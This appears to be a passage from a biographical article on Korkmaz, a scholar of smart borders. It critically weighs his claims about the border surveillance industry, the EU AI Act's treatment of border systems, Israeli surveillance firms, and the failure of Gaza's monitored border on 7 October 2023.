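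In his articles, he relies mainly on citizens for resistance. Refugees are less able to organise against a government, so he wants citizens to do so on their behalf, and his model is the case of the suspended visa algorithm. Campaigners in that case were challenging an identifiable system and an objectionable criterion. Secret phone interception or a foreign drone would be harder to challenge, because the people affected may never find out about it.

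Korkmaz's *Smart Borders, Digital Identity and Big Data* (2025) seems to have drawn few published reactions. A New Zealand bookseller's page for the paperback quotes an endorsement that calls it "brilliant" and "well-informed", but this is advertising rather than an independent assessment.

### The border industry and the EU's AI Act

Korkmaz also appeared in a BBC programme on surveillance and refugees and described a "border industrial complex" that had become hugely profitable for private companies. Large profits give companies a reason to lobby for more surveillance, but voters and politicians may want tighter borders anyway, so the profits do not show that companies cause the policies.

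The programme also visited a high-tech refugee camp on the Greek island of Samos, where residents said the technology made them feel oppressed and dehumanised. Sae Bosco of the charity Samos Volunteers said the technology did little to protect people inside the camp, despite the EU's claims. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, thought that although the EU knew algorithmic surveillance could be harmful, it was moving to protect its own citizens but not migrants.

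The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, partly supports Chander's complaint. Its high-risk category includes lie detectors, risk assessments of travellers, tools that help officials examine asylum and visa applications, and most systems that detect or identify people at borders. Authorities may use these systems if they meet requirements such as human oversight. The Act generally bans AI that infers people's emotions at work and in schools, but not at borders.

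### Gaza and the weakness of virtual borders

On 6 February 2024, four months into the war in Gaza, Korkmaz (2024) argued on Transforming Society, his book publisher's blog, that companies and states test war technologies on migrants under the name of smart borders. He wrote that this endangers peace as well as migrants, and that events in Gaza proved it.

Korkmaz's examples include the Israeli companies Elbit, which has a surveillance system on the US border, and Cellebrite, which makes tools that extract data from phones, including deleted data. He also lists arms makers such as Lockheed Martin, Airbus, Safran and Thales, and technology companies such as IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, as investors in the field. He writes that Israeli companies monitored Palestinian protests in Gaza and then marketed their products as "successfully tested". He also writes that Israel sold surveillance technology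 to many countries, including the UK, but he does not name a contract or say which product the UK bought.

Korkmaz's account of Gaza does not quite match his thesis. He describes companies that tested surveillance tools on Palestinians under Israeli military control and then sold the tools for use against asylum seekers. If his account is right, it is good evidence that military technology spreads to borders, but much weaker evidence that armies use migrants to try out weapons. His other examples, the drones in the wars between Armenia and Azerbaijan and between Russia and Ukraine, also show military use without any earlier trial on migrants.

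The claim that smart borders make war more likely has less support. Korkmaz reasons that a system that can see miles beyond a border can also spy on the neighbouring country, and that states with better means of control have less reason to settle disputes through diplomacy. The first is clearly possible. The second needs a case in which border surveillance helped to start a conflict or ended negotiations, and he gives none. He also points out that some companies sell both the weapons that force people to flee and the equipment that detects them when they do. This may be a good moral objection to those companies, but it does not show that their border business causes wars.

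Korkmaz ends the article by arguing that virtual borders can weaken security. They let a state watch a larger area with fewer people, but they can fail or be hacked. A government that trusts its technology too much may then have too few guards in place. In his view, the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 "proved" this.

Some evidence supports this. *The New York Times* reported in November 2023 that Hamas's plan called for drones to knock out the cameras and automatic guns along the border, and this happened on the day. But the newspaper also reported that Israeli officials had obtained the plan more than a year earlier and dismissed it as too difficult for Hamas to carry out, which was a failure of human judgement. Confidence in the fence may have contributed to that failure, as Korkmaz would probably argue, but officials can also underestimate an enemy on a border without sensors.

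One failure shows that a heavily monitored border can be overrun, so monitoring alone does not make a border secure. To conclude that the technology made the border weaker than it would otherwise have been, one would also have to compare it with similar borders that had more soldiers and fewer sensors, and count the attacks that the sensors had helped to stop. The case is even less informative about Arizona, where the people crossing are not an armed force trying to destroy the cameras.

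The same difference helps resolve an apparent contradiction in Korkmaz's work, where he presents smart borders as powerful enough to control whole societies but too fragile to protect a country. Both can be true, because an organised army can attack a surveillance system while a family looking for asylum cannot. If so, the technology works best against the people who pose the least danger, which is a stronger criticism than the one he draws from 7 October.

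### Work in 2025 and 2026

The Gaza article is the latest publication on his COMPAS profile. The paperback of Korkmaz's *Smart Borders, Digital Identity and Big Data* came out in September 2025. On 2 October he spoke in a half-hour session on digital inequalities at the Marmara Urban Forum in Istanbul, which introduced him as the founder of his consultancy. He also studies how local authorities use AI, big data and blockchain, and the social and economic effects, according to his biography at the B40 Network.

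Korkmaz has made no known statement on the EU's AI Act or on catastrophic risk from advanced AI. The Gaza article predicts robots on the battlefield, but it treats them as part of an arms build-up by states and companies and does not discuss machines escaping human control. In Red Pepper he wrote that technology has no will of its own and that the interests of capital direct its development. He has written little about AI and jobs since the 2018 article on suppliers, though in Red Pepper he briefly mentioned job losses from automation as one way new technology makes settled citizens vulnerable too.
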